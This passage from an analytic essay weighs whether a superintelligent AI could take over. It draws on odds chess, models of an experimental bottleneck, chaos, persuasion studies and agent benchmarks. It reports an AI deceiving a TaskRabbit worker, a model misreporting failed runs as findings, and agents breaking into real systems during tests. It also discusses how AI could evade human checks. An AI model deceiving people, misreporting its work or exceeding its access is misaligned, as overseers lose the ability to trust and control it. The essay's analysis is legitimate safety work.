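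In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. One serious error by the player usually made the game close, and Leela then won as the player made a series of smaller ones. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a study of games on the chess site Lichess, says that playing the program "feels like playing chess while tired". People keep making mistakes that look avoidable afterwards.

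Players who beat Leela mostly do so the way titotal beat Stockfish, by exchanging pieces. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. The difference is one in both cases, but the side that is behind has 89 per cent of its opponent's material at nine to eight and only 80 per cent at five to four. Exchanges also leave fewer possible moves, and an endgame with a handful of pieces may be simple enough for a human to check every threat. All five human wins at rook odds in Jerusalem came from simplifying into a winning endgame.

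People can also learn the program's weaknesses. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, the Lichess player ArnieChipmunk describes using an eighteenth-century opening with a terrible reputation that he had once written an article about. He expected the program to handle sharp, open positions badly with a knight missing. After several failed attempts, he got the position he wanted and eventually won. A government facing a hostile AI might not be able to keep losing while it looks for a weakness, as he did.

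### Thinking time and the online record

Leela usually spends only a second or two on a move however long the game lasts, so a slower game mainly helps the human. At rook odds, its performance rating was 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman writes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) that at queen odds, the best players lose heavily with one minute for the whole game, but some come out ahead with one extra second per move. Benjamin won the knight-odds match by 4.5 to 3.5. After the first day, Kaufman let Leela examine 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it scored better, though he thought this might be a coincidence.

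The chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, complained that very fast games prove nothing because it is too easy to overlook something. Kaufman agreed that the program's rating would fall by several hundred points in long games, but said that these are harder to organise and make cheating harder to detect. The complaint is fair if the question is how well people play at their best. But time is also a resource, and an AI might choose to act when people have little of it. A break-in that takes minutes is more like a fast game, while an attempt to build an army over several years would give people time to think and consult each other.

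The online records probably exaggerate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning regularly stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay interested. People also tend to copy the program's fast pace, which makes them play worse than usual. One reader added that players resign more readily because nothing is at stake and Leela will always accept another game. One group of results on the site came mostly from a single user who had played more than a thousand games. Draws bias the records in the other direction, because Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is far behind. Weaker players accept, which makes the program look worse against them than it is.

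### From the board to a real conflict

titotal's general conclusion has survived, because a large enough handicap still beats Leela. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat it on the ninth attempt when it had no bishops or knights. The win took about 40 minutes. The reader had read chess books as a child and knew that it pays to exchange pieces when ahead. Once Leela had only a couple of pieces left, there were so few possible moves that the reader could check that each was harmless.

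Where the limit lay was much less certain. By December 2024, Leela was performing at a rating of 2000 to 2700 without its queen, depending on the time allowed. titotal's Lichess rating for games of moderate length was 1600. If Leela's 2000 is on the same scale, titotal could expect to score about 9 per cent at queen odds, instead of the 90 per cent achieved against Stockfish. Slower games would improve those chances, but the 90 per cent would still be hard to defend as a measure of what an extra queen is worth.

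A failed attack by a capable AI is weak evidence of safety unless the testers have also tried an AI trained for that kind of attack. Stockfish was far better at chess than any human in 2023, but a sensible tester who relied on it might have wrongly concluded that an extra queen was ample protection, because a program trained for the handicap soon showed that it was not.

Leela's progress depended on practice that an AI planning a takeover would find hard to get. Its developers could run any number of training games against imitations of human players, and Kaufman found little difference between giving odds to such an imitation and giving them to a real player of the same strength. By December 2025, Leela's odds programs had also played more than a million games online, and losing one did them no harm. There is no comparably accurate imitation of a government, a police force or a market in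 a crisis, and people could switch the AI off after a failed takeover. On the other hand, Leela trained against an average of many players and does not study its opponent's past games, while an AI trying to persuade an official could read everything that official had published.

Chess also leaves out much of what decided the historical cases. Cortés made up for his shortage of men by recruiting the Aztecs' enemies, but chess pieces can't change sides. Nor can players hide pieces, pretend to be somebody else or invent new pieces during the game. titotal thinks such possibilities favour the more intelligent side, which seems right when the other side does not use them well. But people can keep secrets and make alliances too, and they would start with far more allies. People playing chess also have to follow the rules until the game ends, whereas the owner of a data centre might turn off the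 AI's power.

The AI would not have to be better than people at everything. McShane describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated a win against Leela as practically certain. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a formation that the attacker cannot break into, and drew the game. McShane notes that humans can easily see what Stockfish missed. Yet Stockfish won the match, and *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that an AI could similarly have blind spots and still win a struggle for control of the future. A blind spot helps people only if they can find it in time and steer the contest towards it, as ArnieChipmunk did with his opening.

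Kaufman's challenge also excluded AI help, which people would have in a real conflict. He refused to pay anyone suspected of using a chess engine, because a player with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would almost certainly beat Leela. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that people would have their own AI tools, and it supports titotal's suggestion that a weaker AI on the human side could be enough. But unlike Stockfish, which has no means of taking Leela's side, a government's AI adviser could be a copy of the system it is supposed to help defeat.

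## What can be learned or predicted without experiments

An AI designing a drug could not practise as easily as Leela did at chess. Sceptics therefore point to an experimental bottleneck, meaning that the time physical tests take limits progress, however good the reasoning. People who expect more of a superintelligence reply that humans learn only a small part of what they could from the evidence they already have.

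### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky gave a very bold version of that reply in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. People on Earth receive a signal from space at one bit per second. Within about five hours they notice that it nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, and they work out that it is a picture sent row by row by beings who see four basic colours instead of three.

Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory might rank below Newton's, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the weaker suggestion that a huge team of human experts could get from one or two frames to something like Galileo's discovery that falling objects accelerate at a constant rate.

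Three video frames of a falling apple are too few to test even Galileo's idea that it falls with constant acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration perfectly, so the fourth frame is the first that could prove the idea wrong.

titotal, who is a computational physicist as well as an opponent of chess programs, objects that a great many theories would fit such a short video. According to Newton, all masses attract one another, yet two apples fall side by side without visibly drawing together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, which doesn't affect the point.) A gentle breeze pushes on them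 several billion times harder. To measure this attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody does that experiment by accident.

To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that something off camera was about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. It could more simply suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein started from the observation that nobody in a closed cabin can tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that already knew the mathematics of curved space might well get from there to the idea of general relativity. But the frames would contain no evidence favouring that idea over its many rivals, so the AI could not rely on it without more evidence.

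One reader of the essay argued that Einstein's theory might look about as simple as Newton's to a mind fluent in that kind of geometry. titotal agreed that the theory was the natural choice for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three frames contain none of that. Another reader estimated that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images hold megabytes, which seems more than enough to identify the right laws. A third replied that a theory that accounts for the images must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and that this description is far longer than the laws. An AI looking for the shortest overall account might therefore get the laws wrong in order to simplify the rest.

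The most useful reply was that astronomers learn a great deal from very little light. For example, they can infer that a planet is circling a star when the star dims slightly at regular intervals. titotal answered that they can do this only because they know physics from experiments on Earth. That is true, but a real AI would have the results of those experiments too, and titotal agrees that no real system would have as little data as the one in the story.

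Einstein's work shows that existing data can support discoveries nobody has made yet. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 without any new experiment. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. It now predicts new structures in minutes, often about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Thought can replace some laboratory work, but in both cases laboratories or observatories had first collected the right data.

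### Intelligence behind two gates

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has tried to put the bottleneck into mathematical form. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates three things that people often run together. Control (C) covers the actions an agent can carry out with its permissions, tools and access. Knowledge (K) covers the relevant facts it can look up without doing new tests or breaking in anywhere. Intelligence (I) is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test, given the same knowledge and computing power. He scores each from 0 to 1 and writes:

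competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term stands for discovering something new and using it, the second for following known procedures, and the third for authority alone, like that of an ordinary man who inherits a dictatorship. Since C appears in every term, an agent that cannot act has no effect, however clever it is. K limits what intelligence can add. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without two thousand years of other people's mathematics and measurements.

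The gates are reasonable, but the proportions come from the formula Luuk chose. The formula equals C × (1 + K + IK), so doubling control always doubles competence, while raising intelligence from nothing to the maximum raises competence by at most half. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device, not a calibrated law. Another formula with the same gates could give intelligence ten times the weight.

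The formula also describes an agent at a single moment, but an AI might use its intelligence to gain control by hacking or persuasion. Luuk treats this as a separate step. He argues that institutions can slow it by requiring a physical key or several people's approval for important actions, so that deceiving one employee is not enough. His argument doesn't settle how much control an AI can gain through intelligence, which Patel and Yudkowsky disagree about.

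### How much faster a better guesser can go

To study discovery, Luuk imagines an agent that tests one hypothesis after another. With probability b it picks the best productive hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, each test succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)r. An agent with skill b₁ is therefore faster than one with skill b₂ by a factor of:

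M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] ÷ [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

Luuk gives his "superintelligent" agent a b of 0.9 and his "regular" agent a b of 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds in 91 per cent of its tests and the regular agent in 19 per cent, so M, the ratio of the two rates, is about 4.8.

| Share of hypotheses that are productive (r) | Success per test, b = 0.9 | Success per test, b = 0.1 | Speedup (M) |
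|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 90% | 10% | 9 |

Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but the speedup never exceeds b₁ ÷ b₂, which here is 9.

Luuk then ran 3,000 simulations in which each discovery could make others possible. He measured how long an agent took to make every discovery it could. In some settings he added ten "chokepoints", steps for which the agent had to wait for authorisation.

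| Setting | Time for b = 0.1 | Time for b = 0.9 | Time for a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

Luuk set the time for a test at 100 units in the physical setting and 1 in the digital one. That assumption accounts for most of the gap in his results, where even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. His agents typically confirmed nine to twelve hypotheses, and nine physical tests alone take 900 units.

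In the digital setting, the chokepoints cut the more intelligent agent's lead from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. They add forty or fifty units of waiting, which matters much more to an agent that would otherwise finish in ten units than to one that needs ninety. A compulsory delay is therefore an easy way to defend against a fast opponent, provided the opponent cannot get round it.

### What the ceiling depends on

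The ceiling of 9 depends entirely on the values 0.9 and 0.1, and nobody has measured b for human scientists. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with an agent whose b was 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100 and the simulated speedup in the physical setting rose to 55.

We can estimate the ceiling without knowing b. A perfect selector would run only the tests that succeed, so the most it can gain is one divided by the share of tests that succeed today. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so perfect foresight could cut the number of trials by at most a factor of ten. The ceiling is much higher where researchers have little idea which tests will succeed, as when a laboratory screens 10,000 compounds to find one worth pursuing.

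Luuk's agents test one hypothesis at a time, but if nine discoveries do not depend on one another, nine laboratories working in parallel could confirm them all in 100 units instead of 900. Luuk notes that extra laboratories cannot save a perfect selector any time if each discovery needs the one before it, and that an AI would need a lot of money and permission to run so many laboratories.

Running tests in parallel also helps a weaker guesser more than a stronger one. An agent that succeeds in 19 per cent of its tests has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success if it runs ten at once. People own nearly all the laboratories, so they could offset much of an AI's advantage in judgement by running more tests.

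Better-designed tests could reduce the need for good guesses. Suppose one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated. Finding it takes about 500 tests on average if the bottles are tested one by one, but only ten if each test mixes samples from half the remaining bottles. Luuk replies to this kind of objection that his perfect selector already wastes no tests, so more informative results could not improve on it much. He is right about the bottles, since a perfect selector would pick the contaminated one first. But his minimum of one test per discovery does not apply to experiments that answer many questions at once, such as a sequencing run that reads thousands of genes.

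He also admits that his simulation leaves out better instruments, which could make later tests much faster. Suppose an AI has to run nine tests that take 100 units of time each, and it first spends 300 units on an instrument that cuts each test to 10. It would finish in 390 units instead of 900.

The bottleneck can also slow an AI without making people safe. Luuk describes the growth of a superintelligence's abilities in the physical world as an explosion in slow motion, with each major advance taking months to years. But if an AI made discoveries nine times as fast as its rivals, it would be eighty years ahead of them after a decade. The delay would protect people only if they used it to notice and respond.

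### Fields where a computer can check the answer

Mathematicians can now check a proof without waiting for a physical process, by writing it in the language of a program such as Lean, which confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to make sure the theorem in the code is the one they care about.

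On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof has about 17 million lines. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler problem towards the full one, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

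Earlier that month, an AI system built by the company Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. An earlier attempted solution, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to contain a mistake (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The AI system found its proof on the third day of its run, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу*, 2026). The proof-checking software Lean confirmed the proof.

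On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers grows as the width of the tables to the power 9/4, and that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected proving any power above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science.

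These results support Yudkowsky's side in one respect, because AI found arguments that generations of experts had looked for and missed. But the last two also prove that something is impossible, so even a superintelligence can't find a faster way to multiply those tables.

Unlike the 10th-century judge who could not tell whether an air conditioner would work, people can trust the Riemann proof without understanding it, because a program can check it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Such checking is possible only because mathematics has exact rules for what counts as a proof, and there is no similar program for a business plan or a proposed treaty.

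Luuk accepts mathematics as an exception to the bottleneck, but points out that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds something with it. A more worrying exception, which he also accepts, is that an AI attacking software or moving money can see the result of each attempt and try again within seconds. Because human tools are largely digital, the experimental bottleneck gives people the least protection against the methods a confined AI could use. It protects them best against new weapons and materials, which an AI limited to existing technology could not use.

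### Fields that have to wait

Chemists estimate that about 10³³ molecules might work as drugs. An AI could pick candidates far better than people can, but Luuk notes that someone must then make the substance, which takes days to weeks, and test whether it is poisonous, which takes weeks to months. Clinical trials take years, and some side effects appear only after decades. Better predictions shorten the list of candidates, but researchers must still wait to see how the disease progresses in patients.

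Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from little evidence. Luuk replies that such conclusions become knowledge only when someone confirms them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

However, people often act on conclusions they have not confirmed. The Manhattan Project's physicists were so sure their uranium bomb would work that they never detonated one before Hiroshima. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium design, so they tested it in New Mexico first. Their confidence in the uranium bomb rested on years of laboratory measurements, but it let them skip the last and most conspicuous test. An AI willing to accept a 10 per cent risk of failure could skip more tests than a drug regulator would allow, although a failed attempt might reveal what it was doing.

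### Errors that grow

Some things remain unpredictable even when the laws behind them are known exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. For example, consider a rule that multiplies a number by ten at every step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If the number starts at 0.3141592 and a forecaster measures it as 0.3141593, the error grows tenfold at each step, and after six steps the forecast is 0.3 when the true value is 0.2.

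| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3141592 | 0.3141593 | 0.0000001 |
| 3 | 0.1592 | 0.1593 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The forecaster knows the rule perfectly and makes no mistakes in applying it, yet after six steps an error of one ten-millionth has become a tenth of the whole range. In general:

steps ahead = log(tolerable error ÷ starting error) ÷ log(growth per step)

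For each further step, the forecaster would have to measure the starting number ten times more precisely, so predicting six steps further would take a millionfold improvement. A cleverer forecaster would need the same precision.

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied chaos for AI Impacts, argues that chaos would keep even a superintelligence from being omniscient. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the same place. Better instruments would extend that limit a little, but quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty unavoidable. Heninger also notes that single nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically. It is not settled whether the whole brain does, but if it does, even a superintelligence could not foresee every response of a person it was trying to manipulate.

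That would make it hard to control one particular person for years, but it would be a much weaker defence against fraud, because averages can be predictable even when individual cases are not. A scammer who writes to 100,000 people and expects one in a thousand to reply doesn't need to know which hundred will.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Barak and Edelman use the same idea to support their view that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive. They expect a sophisticated forecaster's advantage over a simple rule of thumb to shrink as forecasts reach further ahead, and eventually disappear. They borrow the psychologist Philip Tetlock's idea of a "Goldilocks zone" of questions, between those anyone can answer and those nobody can. In weather forecasting, heavy computation improves forecasts days to weeks ahead. If politics and business are similar, an AI would gain little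 from plans that depend on events ten years away.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala agrees that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. The superforecasters were people working a few hours a day, so an AI that could weigh many more possibilities might predict even further ahead. But 300 days is well short of the ten-year plans that Barak and Edelman have in mind.

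Another reply is that a planner often doesn't need a long forecast. A reader of Heninger's argument pointed out that people deal with the weather mainly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. An AI seeking power could similarly prepare for many outcomes and take opportunities as they arise. Barak and Edelman's argument is much weaker against that approach than against a plan fixed years in advance.

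Chaos can even help someone who is able to intervene, because it magnifies small pushes as well as small errors. In the table above, adding 0.0001 to the number at step 3 would change the number at step 6 by 0.1. In the 1980s, NASA used this effect to send a spacecraft that was low on fuel to a comet, by making small course corrections where the combined gravity of the Earth and Moon would amplify them.

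The comet mission had two advantages that a plotter would lack. NASA could measure very precisely where the spacecraft was, and nobody was pushing it the other way. Another reader of Heninger's argument observed that opponents who watch closely and correct often can cancel a small push before it grows. A rumour might start a bank run if nobody answered it, but a central bank can stop one if it responds within hours by offering to lend. An AI could react faster than the bank's officials, but it would still have to wait for depositors to hear the rumour and decide what to do.

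An AI would also have to acquire the skill needed to steer people. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters do well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists do badly. Sotala attributes much of the difference to feedback, because a weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. An AI trying to take over a country would be more like the intelligence analyst, since it would rarely face the same situation twice and might wait years to learn whether an early move was wise. It could practise some of the same skills on smaller tasks that give results within days, such as winning customers or negotiating with suppliers.

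## What AI agents have achieved so far through human channels

People have already given some of these smaller tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a job over many steps by operating software themselves. Agents have done freelancers' work, raised money for charity, run a shop and broken into other organisations' computers. Most of this happened in tests that people had set up and could stop, so it is better evidence of what agents can do than of whether they could keep what they gained.

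### Freelance work

An AI could try to earn money by looking for work online, as a person would. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents do such work, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raised the average price to $633. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

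In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Many failures were crude. Agents handed in corrupted files, drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next, or made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

| When | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
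| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The two middle figures come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Better working conditions explain part of the rise. By mid-2026, testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts. The models also improved quickly. In Anthropic's results, the previous version of Fable scored 17.9 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent.

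An agent could support itself on such work only if it earned more than it cost to run. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on computing for each project. If it spent the full $150 each time and clients paid the average price for the 15.8 per cent of projects they accepted, it would earn about $100 per attempt and lose $50. Fable 5.2, at 41.3 per cent and the same cost, would earn about $261 and make a profit. However, the projects that agents complete may be cheaper than average. The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value. If the same were true of Fable 5.2, it would earn about $125 per attempt and lose money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for the previous version, so the real cost may have fallen.

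The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. These omissions matter a great deal to Patel's argument, because he thinks power comes from getting other people to cooperate. An agent that disappointed three in five clients would soon struggle to find new ones.

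AIs are also poor judges of such work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. A business run entirely by such AIs would often send customers bad work without detecting the faults.

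Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 per cent of the standards a human employee would have to meet. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch now partly automates one job, making basic charts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the employee standard.

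### Persuasion

An agent that can't do something itself might persuade a person to do it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments of 2025, with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most effective model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points towards its side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

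Models were most persuasive when instructed to give facts and evidence, and less persuasive when they relied on stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI would find each person's hidden weakness, although the models knew only a few facts about each participant and had only one conversation in which to use them.

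Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

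| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It sent 294 words within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. It had won by making about 37 factual claims per conversation instead of 12, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The debaters could understand how they had lost but couldn't type fast enough to do the same, so the result supports Karnofsky's argument from numbers and speed more than the argument from unimagined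 strategies.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The AI mostly persuaded people who already sympathised with the cause.

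In the comparison with experts, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This result is only weak evidence against their prediction, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests.

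The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

These participants had also agreed to a conversation, and few people would ordinarily spend a quarter of an hour letting a chatbot try to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that agreement. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. After a month, they instructed it to argue covertly with some users about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against the user's own view, but only when the topic came up naturally.

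Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the payment, the eight weeks would have changed about 1 per cent of votes, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the single conversation would have changed about 21 per cent.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of chances to bring up basic income. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40 per cent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. But this explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, the average effect on them would be 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks persuade people much less than a sustained argument does, however often they occur.

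An AI trying to gain power would need far more from its helpers than a signature or a few pence. Lee doubted that an AI could find people who would work for it secretly for months, and none of these experiments asked anybody to do that. Because the effects fade, an AI would also have to keep talking to the people it had won over. This would take little effort, since it can hold thousands of conversations at once, but each conversation would be another chance for somebody to notice.

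### Hiring people and running shops

The best-known case of an AI hiring somebody comes from a safety test of GPT-4, which OpenAI described when it released the model in 2023. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit and asked for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had poor eyesight. Accounts of the test often leave out that the researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

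Agents had more freedom in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several of them work together on a shared goal. In 2025 they set out to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They planned an interactive performance in a San Francisco park and sent out invitations. Twenty-three people came, and a human volunteer hosted the evening. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the event as an early example of AIs physically coordinating a group of humans. Many of the guests presumably came because AIs had organised it, and that novelty will wear off.

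Also in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from the company Andon Labs filled the shelves. It lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Later models did better, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* who tried a version of the shop in December 2025 persuaded the AI to give away nearly everything. The shops show that people can talk an AI into bad decisions, while writers on AI takeover mostly worry about what an AI could talk people into. Several customers working together also have an advantage over a single shopkeeper.

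By late 2026 agents could plan a much better business. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch one that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before local governments asked for bids. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the result. Fable estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent.

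The agent then began scheduling the work and asked whether it could start sending requests for public records. Mollick stopped it because he was worried it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. He thought he could make a real attempt at the business if he added a few hours of human work a week. That is much less help than the 2025 shop needed, but many times the 20 minutes a month he had offered.

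### Crowds and loyal users that nobody planned

Some of the most striking effects happened without any AI trying to cause them. In October 2024, a crowd gathered in Dublin for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, after a website that used AI to help write its pages listed the event. The crowd went home once the police announced online that there was no parade.

Users' demand for the return of GPT-4o was also unplanned, a side effect of training that rewarded answers people liked. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days, so users changed a large company's decision. But OpenAI still had the authority to withdraw the model, and did so again in February 2026.

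People have gathered in a street and pestered a company because of something an AI wrote, but these were accidents, so they don't show that an AI could bring about a result it had chosen. Only deliberate attempts can test that ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares call steering, and those attempts have done worse so far. The Dublin listing drew hundreds of people by mistake, while the AI Village's agents worked for weeks to attract 23.

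The comparison is unfair to the agents in one way, because Dublin, like the conquistadors who found an empire, is famous for being an exception. AIs write an enormous amount of text every day, and nearly all of it draws no crowd. A capable agent could still learn from such accidents by noticing which messages spread and sending more like them.

### Break-ins

Agents have gone furthest beyond what their makers intended when working with software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. It concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that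 the systems were real but had not tried to conceal their actions.

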